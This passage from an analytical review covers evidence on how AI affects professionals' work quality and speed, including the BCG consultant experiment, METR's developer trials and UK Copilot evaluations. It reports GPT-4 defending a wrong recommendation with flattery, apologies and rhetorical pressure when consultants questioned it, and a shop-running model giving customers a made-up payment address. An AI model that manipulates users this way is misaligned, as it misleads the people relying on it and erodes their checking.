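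Some of the same researchers later studied the conversations, in what appears to be the same brand case. *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an MIT Sloan article by Walsh, describes 72 consultants who questioned GPT-4 in the chat to check its recommendation. GPT-4 mostly restated the recommendation, at first with more statistics and then, if the consultant persisted, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical arguments and appeals to partnership.

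Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants in the study as 244, the same number that had AI for the brand case. If the 72 were part of that group, only about 30% of AI users questioned the recommendation in the chat, and the rest either accepted it or checked it themselves against the files. Walsh doesn't report how many of the 72 chose the wrong brand, so it isn't clear how much GPT-4's replies influenced them.

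Downes, who blogs about learning, objects that the study used a model from 2023 and doubts that the case has a correct answer. He argues that a business student might also defend an analysis against a professor's judgment. His doubt about the answer is hard to sustain, since 84.5% of the consultants who worked without AI reached the answer the case's designers intended. The consultants all had the same employer and similar training, but that is a weak reason to think the answer was arbitrary. His objection about the model's age is stronger, because developers have changed how chatbots respond to criticism several times since 2023.

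Other experiments have measured over-reliance more directly. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes five, with 3,132 participants, in which Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro designed the questions so that the AI's advice was almost always wrong. Participants could answer "I don't know", but access to the advice nearly eliminated that answer. Rewarding accuracy made people more accurate and more willing to admit ignorance, but it did not reduce the effect of having AI. This fits the result at BCG, where the prospect of a better bonus did not stop consultants from accepting GPT-4's answer.

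### What one chosen case can prove

The researchers looked for a case that GPT-4 would get wrong, and tested and revised the tasks several times before the experiment. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, writes in *centaurs and cyborgs* on his blog, One Useful Thing, that this "wasn't easy", because GPT-4 could do most of what consultants do. The result shows that AI can make capable, motivated professionals worse at familiar work, but because the researchers selected the case this way, it cannot show how often this happens. Dell'Acqua and his co-authors acknowledge that relying on a single case is a limitation.

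Whether AI is worth using depends on how often it lowers quality and how long the mistakes take to fix. Suppose a consultant has ten tasks that take an hour each, and AI saves 25% of the time on nine of them, or 2.25 hours in all. On the tenth, it raises the chance of a wrong answer by 19 percentage points. Ignoring any time saved on that task, AI is worth using only if a wrong answer takes less than about 12 hours to fix (2.25 divided by 0.19). If AI lowers quality on only one task in fifty, the limit rises to more than 60 hours. A weak internal draft would take much less time than that to fix, but a mistaken recommendation to a client could take far more.

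To estimate how often AI lowers the quality of consultants' work, researchers would have to take tasks from that ordinary work, without choosing them for difficulty, and randomly assign whether AI may be used on each, as Becker and colleagues did with programmers. They would also need someone to judge whether each result is correct, which is expensive when the work has no answer key.

AI can make mistakes on a task and still help people do it better. The assistant in the Los Angeles court trial made mistakes, but students who used it were still more accurate overall. AI lowers quality only when it misleads more people who would have been right than it corrects people who would have been wrong. On the brand case, few consultants needed correcting because 84.5% could solve it without AI. GPT-4 might have done much less harm on a case that most consultants also found hard.

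### Whether workers can know the boundary in advance

The BCG consultants were doing familiar work, and nothing about the brand case suggested that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Gans (2026) offers an economic model of this problem in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. In it, the main difficulty is that users may know how good an AI model is on average but not how reliable it is on the task in front of them.

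In the model, tasks are points along a line, and the correct answer drifts at random from one point to the next, so nearby tasks have similar answers. The AI knows the correct answer at scattered points, with an average of λ points per unit of length. For a task between two known points, it draws a straight line between their answers. If the task lies at a distance a from one known point and b from the other, the expected squared error is

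ab/(a + b)

The error is zero at the known points and largest in the middle of a gap. Its average over a gap of length X is X/6.

The average error a user experiences is 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) one would expect from the average gap length of 1/λ. A randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, because long gaps cover more of the line, so the average gap around a task is 2/λ. Gans illustrates this with a bridge that has a 2-meter span and an 8-meter span. The average span is 5 meters, but someone walking across spends 80% of the way on the longer one, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 meters.

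Gans assumes that AI is worth using on a task when the expected error is below some limit q, which is low when mistakes are serious or checking is difficult. A user who can't see the gaps should use AI for everything if 1/(3λ) is no more than q, and for nothing otherwise. A user who can see them should use AI only on tasks where the error is below q, and can then benefit even from a model too unreliable to use on everything. Knowing where a model is reliable can therefore help as much as having a better model.

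A better model, with more known points, makes fewer errors everywhere but does not spread them more evenly. Doubling the supports on the bridge shortens the spans to 1 and 4 meters, but the walker still spends 80% of the way on the longer ones. People can learn from experience where a model works, but Gans shows that they learn slowly when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability varies sharply between similar tasks.

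The model is not based on data, and the doubling of the error depends on how one measures the average. A test on tasks sampled at random from real work would measure the error users experience. The user in the model also cannot inspect an answer before accepting it, whereas the BCG consultants had the interview notes. The model fits work that is hard to check, such as open-ended legal research, better than it fits the brand case. In that case, the consultants could not tell in advance that the task was beyond the AI's abilities, but the mistake was easy enough to find that most of the control group avoided it.

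The experiment does support one of Gans's main points, that being skilled at using AI is different from knowing where it works. The prompting overview helped consultants do better product development work with GPT-4, raising the average grade by about 0.2 points. It did not help them see that GPT-4 was wrong about the brands, and may have made them less likely to notice.

How helpful an AI seems is also an unreliable guide to the quality of the work. In an experiment at Microsoft Research, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, asked 297 workers to write two short briefs with AI. For the first, a random half used an interface that made them set goals and break down the task before the AI wrote a draft. This group wrote better briefs, and the advantage lasted into the second brief, when everyone used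 the ordinary interface. Yet they rated the AI as less helpful and more mentally demanding. The experiment was not preregistered and didn't test whether people caught the AI's mistakes, but it gives a reason to doubt workers who judge an AI tool by how easy the work feels.

A model could also warn users by stating how confident it is. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human judgment, cites a 2024 study in which models mostly claimed to be 80% to 100% confident whether or not they were right. If newer models can flag their doubtful answers more accurately, users would know where the AI is reliable, which Gans's blind user does not.

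### How far the frontier has moved since 2023

Models have improved greatly since the experiment. Margondai and colleagues give the example of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. In late 2023 experts scored 65% and the best model 39%, and within about a year the leading models had passed the experts. Where AI has overtaken experts on tests of this kind, it has usually gone from well below their level to at least matching it in one to two years.

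The progress has also been uneven. In *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 post on One Useful Thing, Mollick wrote that AI had recently gone from famously weak to strong at very hard mathematics, but still had trouble with simple visual puzzles and running a vending machine. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner describes a model that ran a small shop for Anthropic employees. It sometimes gave customers a made-up payment address, and it sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't checked their cost. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these examples, so the examples illustrate the unevenness rather than today's weaknesses.

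The closest evidence to the brand case concerns business strategy. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested 34 models on a simulation that business schools use for teaching. The player runs a battery company for eight periods and divides its research budget between an established technology, which brings in about 80% of revenue, and a new one. The score combines total profit, total revenue and final revenue from the new technology.

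Scores rose from GPT-3.5 to the models of early 2025, several of which beat the average of 249 MBA students. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest. But GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, from the second half of 2025, scored below both the students and the earlier models, although they did better on most other tests. These newer models earned high profits but invested too little in the new technology.

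Part of this decline depends on how the score weighs profit against future growth, and a company that cared mainly about profit would have ranked the models differently. The models also played alone, so the simulation measured the quality of their decisions, not how much they would help or mislead a manager. Even so, a manager who chose the newest model for its lead on science and programming tests would have got worse advice by this score. Newer models can get worse at a particular kind of task while improving at most others.

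The 2026 article gives results on the brand case only for GPT-4, and notes that any task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out. The brand case very probably has, because it involves a spreadsheet, a few interviews and a single correct answer, and current models are good at combining a small set of documents. Anyone who tests them on it would need to change the names and figures, since the case has been public for years and models may have been trained on descriptions of it. Allen and McDonald disguised their simulation for the same reason. If current models do solve the case, only the 19-point drop is out of date, since people may still accept wrong answers on whatever tasks current models get wrong.

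### Whether better AI makes the remaining errors harder to catch

A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, but people may check its work less and miss a larger share of them. Overall quality can still improve. Suppose a model is wrong on 30% of tasks and workers catch 60% of its errors, so 12% of the finished work is wrong. If a better model is wrong on 5% of tasks, and workers trust it more and catch only 10% of its errors, 4.5% of the finished work is wrong.

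Over-reliance on AI lowers average quality only while the AI is wrong more often than the people relying on it. On the brand case, 15.5% of the consultants got the wrong answer without AI, so a model that was wrong on fewer than 15.5% of such cases would improve the average result even if every consultant copied its answer.

However, average quality can improve while the worst cases get worse. In Gans's model, a careful user avoids AI until it is good enough to use blindly, and then uses it for everything, including tasks in the widest gaps, where its errors are largest. Errors can also repeat across an organization. Consultants who all use the same model may make the same mistake, so a colleague may see no difference between their answers, and a reviewer who also uses the model may miss it.

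There is some evidence that trust in AI reduces checking. Margondai and colleagues cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. This does not show that confidence caused the difference, because people may trust AI most on easy tasks that need little thought.

People who rely on AI for long enough may also lose the skill they need to check it. A study of 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the colon for growths that can turn into cancer, compared examinations they did without AI before and after they started using AI for other examinations. The rate at which they found such growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Critics point out that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect the rate.

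A study of GPT-4's persuasive replies recommends checking its answers outside the chat and using a separate AI system to criticize them, but its experiment included neither measure. A second model may help less if it shares the first one's blind spots. The Los Angeles court trial provides better support for using quoted passages. But in the brand case, quotations would have helped only if GPT-4 had picked the right ones. A consultant shown accurate figures from the spreadsheet would still have had to read the interviews to learn why the figures were misleading.

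## Reported gains against measured gains

Checking a worker's estimate of the time AI saves requires measuring the same work, which researchers have rarely done. In the report on its 2026 survey, METR could name only one study in which researchers both asked people about their gains and measured them in an experiment. That study was METR's own trial of software developers in early 2025. The developers thought AI had shortened their tasks by 20%, but it had lengthened them by 19%. The perception gap is the difference between the gain workers report and the gain researchers measure for the same work.

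### Sixteen developers on their own projects

Becker and colleagues chose 16 developers who knew their projects well, having worked on them for five years and made 1,500 changes to them on average. The projects were open-source, averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and included scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. METR paid the developers $150 an hour to fix bugs and add features that they would have worked on anyway.

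Developers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it. On tasks with AI, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. Developers recorded their screens and noted how long each task took, including time spent on changes that a colleague requested after reviewing the code. At the end of the study, they estimated how much AI had changed their speed.

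The developers finished 136 tasks with AI and 110 without. The average time was 34% longer with AI, but part of that was chance, because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. The developers had forecast that these tasks would take 116 minutes each without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. Becker and his co-authors adjusted for this with a regression:

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

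T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. The equation in effect compares tasks that developers expected to take equally long, and e^β − 1 is the percentage change in time due to AI. Tasks took an estimated 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), which is equivalent to a 16% loss in output per hour (2% to 28%).

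The developers had forecast a time saving of 24%, so working with the tools barely changed their estimate. METR also described the trial to 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts and paid them more for accurate predictions. Their forecasts were further off, at 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers recorded their time accurately. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% by their own notes and 25% by the length of the recordings. They knew how long each task had taken but misjudged how long it would have taken without AI. Every survey of time savings relies on the same guess. They also gave a single estimate for the whole study, some of them weeks after their last task, so it may reflect their general impression of the tools more than their memory of particular tasks.

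### Why AI slowed the developers down

METR considered 21 possible explanations. It found evidence for five and against six, and could not settle the other ten. Even the five are tentative, because there is little data to test each explanation.

Over-optimism about AI is one of the five factors. The developers were free not to use AI, so if they had judged its usefulness correctly, they would have used it only where it helped and would not have lost time. The perception gap therefore partly explains the slowdown.

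The developers' expertise also left little for AI to add. The slowdown was greater on tasks where they rated themselves experts and smaller on tasks where they had to look things up. One developer who was using a feature of the version-control program Git for the first time thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Another, who maintained a specialized part of a project, said no AI agent could do better than they could there.

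The remaining three explanations concern the AI's performance on these projects. Developers reported that it did worse in large and complex code, sometimes changing unrelated parts of a file. It also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay so that the program would work with old data. Its output was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to the code they accepted. They spent about 9% of their time on AI tasks reviewing and cleaning up its output, and another 4% waiting for it. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a somewhat larger share doing nothing on screen.

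METR ruled out several simpler explanations. Developers broke the rules in only 3 of 54 recordings of tasks without AI. Those who used similar editors for both kinds of task were still 24% slower with AI. About 12% of tasks had not yet gone through review, so METR estimated the time for final changes. Even under extreme assumptions about that time, the slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%.

The evidence is less clear on whether the developers did more work per task with AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time, but the difference could be due to chance, and longer code is not necessarily more useful. Developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what one would expect if extra work explained the slowdown.

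### How far the result reaches

The most common criticism is that 16 people are too few. The interval from 2% to 39% accounts for chance variation among tasks, but not among developers. Accounting for both makes the interval somewhat wider, and even a slightly wider interval would include zero. It is therefore less certain than the headline result implies that AI slowed these developers at all. The perception gap is much more certain, because even if AI lengthened their tasks by only 2%, their estimate was wrong by 22 percentage points.

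Becker and his co-authors acknowledge that experts working on code they know well are also a minority of programmers, and that their results are consistent with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code. METR (2025) worried that readers would overgeneralize the result, in part because it had recently published research in which AI completed tasks that take people one to two hours. One of the 16 developers in the study raised this as their main objection in a LessWrong post, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. The developer found it plausible that AI had slowed people down while they believed the opposite, and was now less confident about feeling faster.

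Some critics argue that the developers did not know the tool well enough, since only 44% had used Cursor before. Those who had were slowed about as much as the rest, and the slowdown did not shrink noticeably over the first 50 hours of use. The only developer then known to have more than 50 hours of experience was about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that mastery might take longer. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had more than 100 hours of experience. Including that developer's tasks moves the estimate for experienced users from about 25% faster to about no change, though two people are too few to show how much long practice helps.

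Paying developers by the hour is another possible weakness, because it can reward slowness. METR considered bonuses for finished tasks but expected developers to split up tasks or lower their standards in response. Hourly pay would distort the comparison only if it slowed people more on tasks with AI than on tasks without it. The extra idle time in the recordings makes this possible, but that time was a small part of the day.

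### Why people overestimate the time saved

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with much simpler work, which gives a clue to what people get wrong. The experiment used 24 short tasks, such as adding two numbers or editing a text. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and another did them either alone or with a chatbot.

The first group expected AI to cut the average time from 97 to 41 seconds. In practice, people took 94 seconds alone and 86 with AI, a saving of 7.5 seconds that could be due to chance. On the easier half of the tasks, AI slowed them from 60 seconds to 70. Their predictions for working alone were accurate, but work with AI took twice as long as they expected. Writing the prompt took 49 seconds on average, and reading and using the answer took 38.

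Trying the tool made the error worse. In a further study, a random half of the participants did their first two tasks with AI and the rest did them alone. Those who had used AI chose it for 44.5% of the later easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were more likely to believe it was faster. Similarly, the developers' estimate barely changed after months of the trial.

People may think they work faster with AI because the work feels easier. In a closely related paper, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), people rated tasks as 0.61 points less effortful with AI on a seven-point scale, but took just as long. Some of METR's developers also said that AI made work less tiring, and 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial. If this explanation is right, workers do benefit from AI, but through more comfortable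 work rather than higher output per hour.

These experiments resemble office work only loosely. They included tasks such as adding two numbers, where a chatbot saves little time, and the people who made the predictions did not do the tasks themselves. The two papers share researchers, tasks and methods, so neither independently confirms the other.

Workers are better at judging where AI helps than how much it helps. In METR's study, AI did not slow developers down on the third of tasks for which they had forecast the largest time savings, and it slowed them down more on tasks for which their forecasts were less optimistic. The law students who worked with GPT-4 identified the assignments on which it had improved their grades most. A firm can therefore learn a good deal about which tasks to give to AI by asking its staff, even if they overestimate the time saved.

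### The UK government's Copilot trials

In late 2024, the British civil service tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers 20,000 employees in 12 organizations over three months. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year.

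That figure comes from a survey with 7,115 responses and no comparison group. Respondents picked a range for the time they saved, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The researchers used the midpoint of each range except the top one, which they counted as 60 minutes. This could make the average too low. But only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, while about a fifth of all license holders were inactive in a typical month. If inactive people saved nothing, the average over all license holders would be about 21 minutes.

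The Department for Work and Pensions ran its own six-month trial of Copilot with 3,549 staff. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports that they saved 19 minutes a day. The department also surveyed 2,535 employees without Copilot, which is better than asking only users, but the outcomes were still self-reported.

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) goes further in checking what people reported. The department gave out 1,000 licenses, about 70% to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. In a one-week diary, 300 people recorded each use of Copilot, how long it took and how long they thought the task would have taken without it. They also noted whether they had used the result and whether they would have done the task at all without Copilot. If either answer was no, the evaluators counted the time spent as a loss.

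These corrections cut the reported saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and on editing documents from 1.7 hours to 0.4. The saving on drafting, which people would mostly have done anyway, fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3. When each kind of task is weighted by how often it appeared in the diaries, the average saving falls from about 63 minutes per use to about 27. Leaving out unused results accounts for about 10 minutes of that drop, and counting extra tasks as losses accounts for the other 26. The second correction is probably too harsh, because it treats a task that someone did only because of Copilot as worthless.

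The department also watched 11 employees do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without, and had someone mark the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Saving reported in diaries | Observed time without Copilot | Observed time with Copilot | Accuracy without and with Copilot (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing reports | 1.6 hours | 42 minutes | 13 minutes | 2.5 and 4 |
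| Data analysis in Excel | 2 hours | 21 minutes | 25 minutes | 2.7 and 1.5 |
| Presentation slides | 0.8 hours | 19 minutes | 11 minutes | 5 and 1.5 |
| Writing emails | 0.2 hours | 7.7 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 4 and 4.3 |

The table shows the diary savings before any correction. The summarizing results support the diaries, since Copilot made the work both faster and better. The data analysis results contradict them, because the people with Copilot were slower and less accurate. Copilot sped up making slides, but the slides were much worse, so the time saved would probably have gone into fixing them. With two or three people on each side of every comparison, one slow or skilled employee could have reversed any of these results. The department concluded that the observed tasks showed similar trends to the diaries and that bias in people's reports was small, but eleven people, with conflicting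 results on two of the four tasks, are not enough to support that.

The evaluators wrote that they "did not find robust evidence" that the time savings were improving productivity. They added that measuring productivity had not been a key aim and that they had collected little data on it. The pilot therefore does not show that Copilot had no effect. Some staff said they had spent the time saved on strategic work, others on training or a lunchtime walk.

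### Speed gains and value gains

Even an accurate report of a speed gain can overstate the gain in value. In METR's survey, whose respondents included software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers, the median reported speed gain was threefold and the median reported value gain was at most twofold.

An example adapted from METR's report shows how this can happen. A researcher works 40 hours, 36 of them as usual. In the other four, an AI agent builds a project website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the researcher can truthfully report a speed gain of 3.9 times. But without AI, the researcher would have skipped the website and spent the four hours reading papers. If the website is worth six hours of ordinary work, the week is worth 42 hours instead of 40, a value gain of 5%.

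A perfect record of the researcher's time would confirm every number in this example. The error comes from treating the 156 hours as work that someone needed. The Copilot diaries suggest that the same error occurs in ordinary offices, since most of the drop in reported savings came from tasks that people took on only because they had the tool.

The hours a task would have taken by hand can also understate its value, for example when AI makes an important analysis feasible for the first time. METR's rule that the value gain lies between the gains on old and new tasks depends on people knowing where AI helps. The developers METR studied used AI on tasks where it slowed them down, and someone who shifts work toward such tasks could lose value while reporting a gain.

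The value answers may themselves be too high. METR asked the question in three ways: how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, how many copies of the respondent without AI the employer would need, and what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI. The time and fraction answers should have been roughly inverses, but they differed noticeably. METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more, and thought that one person's agents were doing an impressive amount of work, though probably more in quantity than in value.

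METR's own staff reported the lowest value gains of any group. METR leans toward thinking they lowered their estimates because they knew about the earlier trial, which would make those estimates more accurate. But they may have overcorrected, or their work may have suited AI less well. What people have read about AI seems to affect how much they say it helps them.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and people with strong views on AI may be more likely to finish a long survey about it. The survey is therefore better evidence of what enthusiastic technical workers believe than of how much the average engineer gains from AI.

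### What to subtract from a reported gain

METR's trial suggests two ways to correct reported gains, which give different results. The first is to subtract 39 percentage points from the reported time saving, because the developers thought AI had saved them 20% of their time when it had made their work take 19% longer. The second is to divide the reported speed gain by about 1.5, because the developers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast when they were really working 0.84 times as fast. The survey's median speed gain was three times, a time saving of 67%. Subtraction reduces this to a 28% saving, or working 1.4 times as fast, while division reduces it to working twice as fast.

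The trial cannot show which method is right, and its confidence interval is wide, with factors from about 1.3 to 1.7. In the experiment with short tasks, people expected AI to make them 2.3 times as fast and it made them 1.1 times as fast, a factor of about 2.2. A correction based on one kind of figure can also produce nonsense when applied to another. Americans who use AI report saving about two hours a week, or 5% of their time, and subtracting 39 points from that would mean that they lose almost 14 hours a week by using AI. The developers estimated the effect on tasks done with AI, whereas the national surveys express the saving as a share of all of a person's work.

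No single correction factor fits every report, but the size of the claim matters. If reports overstate gains by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2, a reported threefold gain would still mean a real gain of 1.4 to 2.3 times, while a reported gain of 1.25 times could mean no gain or a loss. A modest reported saving from experts on familiar work is therefore no evidence that AI helps them at all. A very large one probably reflects some real gain in speed, though not necessarily in value.

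Before applying any such discount, it helps to ask whether the people reporting would have done the work anyway. Leaving out unused results and counting extra tasks as losses cut the savings in the Copilot diaries by more than half, and an employer can make the same correction by adding two questions to a survey. The time one person saves can also create work for others. *Vibe Coding* cites records from 22,000 developers in which individual output rose with AI, but code review time and bugs per developer rose several times faster. A programmer who reports a faster week may not know about the extra hours colleagues spent on the work.

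The studies from 2026 do not settle how large the correction should be. METR's second trial could not do so because it lost too many of the developers who most wanted to use AI. In METR's survey, the median respondent recalled a value gain of 1.3 times for March 2025. That agrees with what developers in METR's first trial believed at the time, but not with what METR measured. This suggests that the same optimism persists, although the respondents were mostly different people doing different work. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, avoided self-reports by starting from the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output. He inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher there achieves. His calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

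METR also notes that the most relevant experiments mostly date from 2024 or earlier and the most relevant surveys from 2025 or later, so better tools may explain part of the difference between their results. With little extra effort, researchers could separate this effect from errors in people's own estimates by asking trial participants, before they see any results, how much time they think AI saved them.

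## Whether trials describe current AI

AI companies release models faster than researchers can run and publish experiments, so most published results describe models that few people still use. New trials are also becoming harder to run, because as AI becomes part of ordinary work, fewer people will agree to join a control group that works without it.

### How old the tested models are

The customer support agents got their assistant in 2020 and 2021, but Brynjolfsson and his co-authors released their results in 2023 and in a journal in 2025. The Copilot field experiments started in 2022 and 2023, and the paper came out in 2024. Noy and Zhang tested GPT-3.5 early in 2023 and published that year. Choi and colleagues' trial with law students and the Boston Consulting Group experiment both used GPT-4 in mid-2023. The law trial appeared in a law review in 2024. The BCG results came out as a working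 paper in September 2023 but not in a journal until 2026. Schwarcz and his co-authors tested o1-preview and a legal tool built on GPT-4o in the fall of 2024, released a preprint in 2025 and published in a journal in 2026. METR's early-2025 trial, mostly with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, had the shortest delay. It ended in June 2025, and the paper appeared the next month.

As of December 2026, the leading models include Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which are much better than the models in the trials above. The newest model in those trials, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is nearly two years old, and GPT-4 is more than three and a half. The current models still have limits. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both of them and four others on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

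Faster publishing would help only a little. Anthropic had released Fable 5 by July 2026 and Fable 5.2 by November, so a team that recruited participants in July and published in November would have been two versions behind. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, also released in November, a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify.

The finding that people overestimate the time AI saves them will probably go out of date more slowly, because it depends less on the model.

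### What a year of model progress adds

Old trials would still be useful if researchers knew how fast the gains grow as models improve. Merali, an economist at Yale, has run two experiments to measure this, each with 13 models of different strength. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports the earlier one, in which 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks, either unaided or with one of the models. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model made the translators 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others.

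For the later experiment, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), Merali recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Screening rejected about 90% of applicants. Merali randomly assigned each participant one of the 13 models or none. The tasks, such as revising a financial report or analyzing a test comparing two web pages, took 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for each acceptable piece of work and another $15 if an experienced professional rated it at least 5 out of 7.

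Merali found that participants with access to any of the models earned 81% more base pay per minute than those without AI. Among the models, each additional year of progress was associated with an 8% cut in task time, or about two minutes off a 25-minute task. That is equivalent to a 9% gain in output per hour.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three years and eight months before Fable 5.2. If the trend held over that period, with task times falling 8% a year, a task would now take about 74% as long as it did with GPT-4. In the trial by Choi and colleagues, students with GPT-4 spent 32% less time drafting a contract. The trend would raise that saving to 50%, and the gain in output per hour from 47% to 100%.

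The trials in law don't show whether the trend is right. The same calculation predicts that the savings of 12% to 32% with GPT-4 would grow to 22% to 40% by the time of o1-preview, but Schwarcz and his co-authors measured 12% to 37%. The assignments differed, which may explain the shortfall.

The 8% is also imprecise. Merali reports a p-value of about 0.04, which implies a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 15% a year. The estimate may also be too high because of how Merali dated the models. Each model's date is the number of months between ChatGPT's launch and the model's release, and the control group's date is zero. If the calculation includes the control group without separately accounting for the effect of having any AI, it will overstate progress. For example, if every model, old or new, cut a 25-minute task to 18 minutes, a line fitted through all the data would still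 slope downward, because the control group, at month zero, took the longest.

Better models did not lead to better finished work in this experiment. On the analytical tasks, people with AI scored about 4.35 out of 7 whichever model they had. The models' own answers, graded separately, ranged from under 4 for the weakest to about 6 for the strongest. Merali concludes that people improved weak models' drafts and made the strongest models' drafts worse. Another possibility is that many participants asked for help with only parts of a task, so they never saw those strong drafts.

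Either way, the law trials suggest the reverse, since newer tools improved the students' work but saved about the same amount of time. The translators' grades also rose with better models, so the limit on quality in Merali's later experiment doesn't apply to all work.

### Whether the trend extends to agents

Merali split the later experiment's tasks into two groups. On analysis and writing tasks, completion time fell by 10.7% for each year of model progress. On tasks that required several steps in other software, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, completion time fell by 4.8% a year, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

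Merali calls the tasks in other software "agentic", which can be misleading because the participants did not have agents. They had a text-only chatbot with little access to tools, so they had to build the chart themselves. The 4.8% result shows that a better chatbot helps only slightly with work outside the chat window. An agent that operates the spreadsheet removes much of that manual work, but the experiment did not measure how much time this would save. Merali acknowledges that the design may underestimate current AI on these tasks.

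Tests of agents working alone show much faster progress. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, when Fable 5 led. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. These figures measure the share of projects completed acceptably, not time saved, and a person working with an agent still has to explain the job and check the result. But given such fast progress, an 8% annual trend estimated with chatbots may not hold for agents.

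### METR's late-2025 trial

METR tested AI agents on real work in a trial that began in August 2025, described in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). The trial included 57 open-source developers with a median of ten years' experience, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Ten of them had taken part in the early-2025 trial, in which AI lengthened tasks by 19%. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR randomized tasks as it had in the earlier trial, but many developers now used agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

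METR estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the ten returning developers (95% interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new ones (15% shorter to 9% longer). These estimates are equivalent to gains in output per hour of 22% and 4%, but both intervals include no effect.

The estimate for returning developers attracted the most attention. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, noticed posts claiming that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost, but METR considers the data too compromised to measure the effect. Comparing the two trials is also risky because only ten of the original 16 developers returned, and those who didn't may have been the ones AI now helps most.

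### Who and what was missing

METR's late-2025 trial had selection effects because some developers and some tasks were missing from it. More developers than before said they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they had chosen, and some declined to take part. One developer from the early trial wanted to help but was reluctant to give up AI.

Many who did take part held back some of their tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

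In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves 6 minutes on each of eight tasks and 36 minutes on each of the other two, for a total saving of 120 out of 600 minutes, or 20%. But the developer doesn't want to risk having to do the last two by hand, and submits only the other eight to the trial. The trial then measures a saving of 48 out of 480 minutes, or 10%. Randomizing the eight submitted tasks can't correct this underestimate.

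Developers in the early-2025 trial overestimated how much time AI saved them, which is a reason to doubt that the withheld tasks had larger gains. If AI would have saved only 6 minutes on the two withheld tasks as well, leaving them out would have changed nothing. However, developers in that trial did have some idea of which tasks suited AI, so the withheld tasks probably did have larger gains on average, though not as large as the developers imagined.

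METR paid developers $150 an hour in the early trial and later cut the rate to $50. It thinks most of the refusals came from developers' higher expectations of AI, but the lower pay probably contributed.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they had to work without AI. If they tended to abandon the longest ones, the unaided tasks they finished were quicker than average, which made AI look less useful.

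The effect of running several agents at once is harder to measure. Suppose a developer starts an agent, spends 40 minutes on something else, and takes 10 minutes to check the result. Recording 50 minutes for the task would hide most of the benefit, and recording 10 would leave out the time lost switching between jobs.

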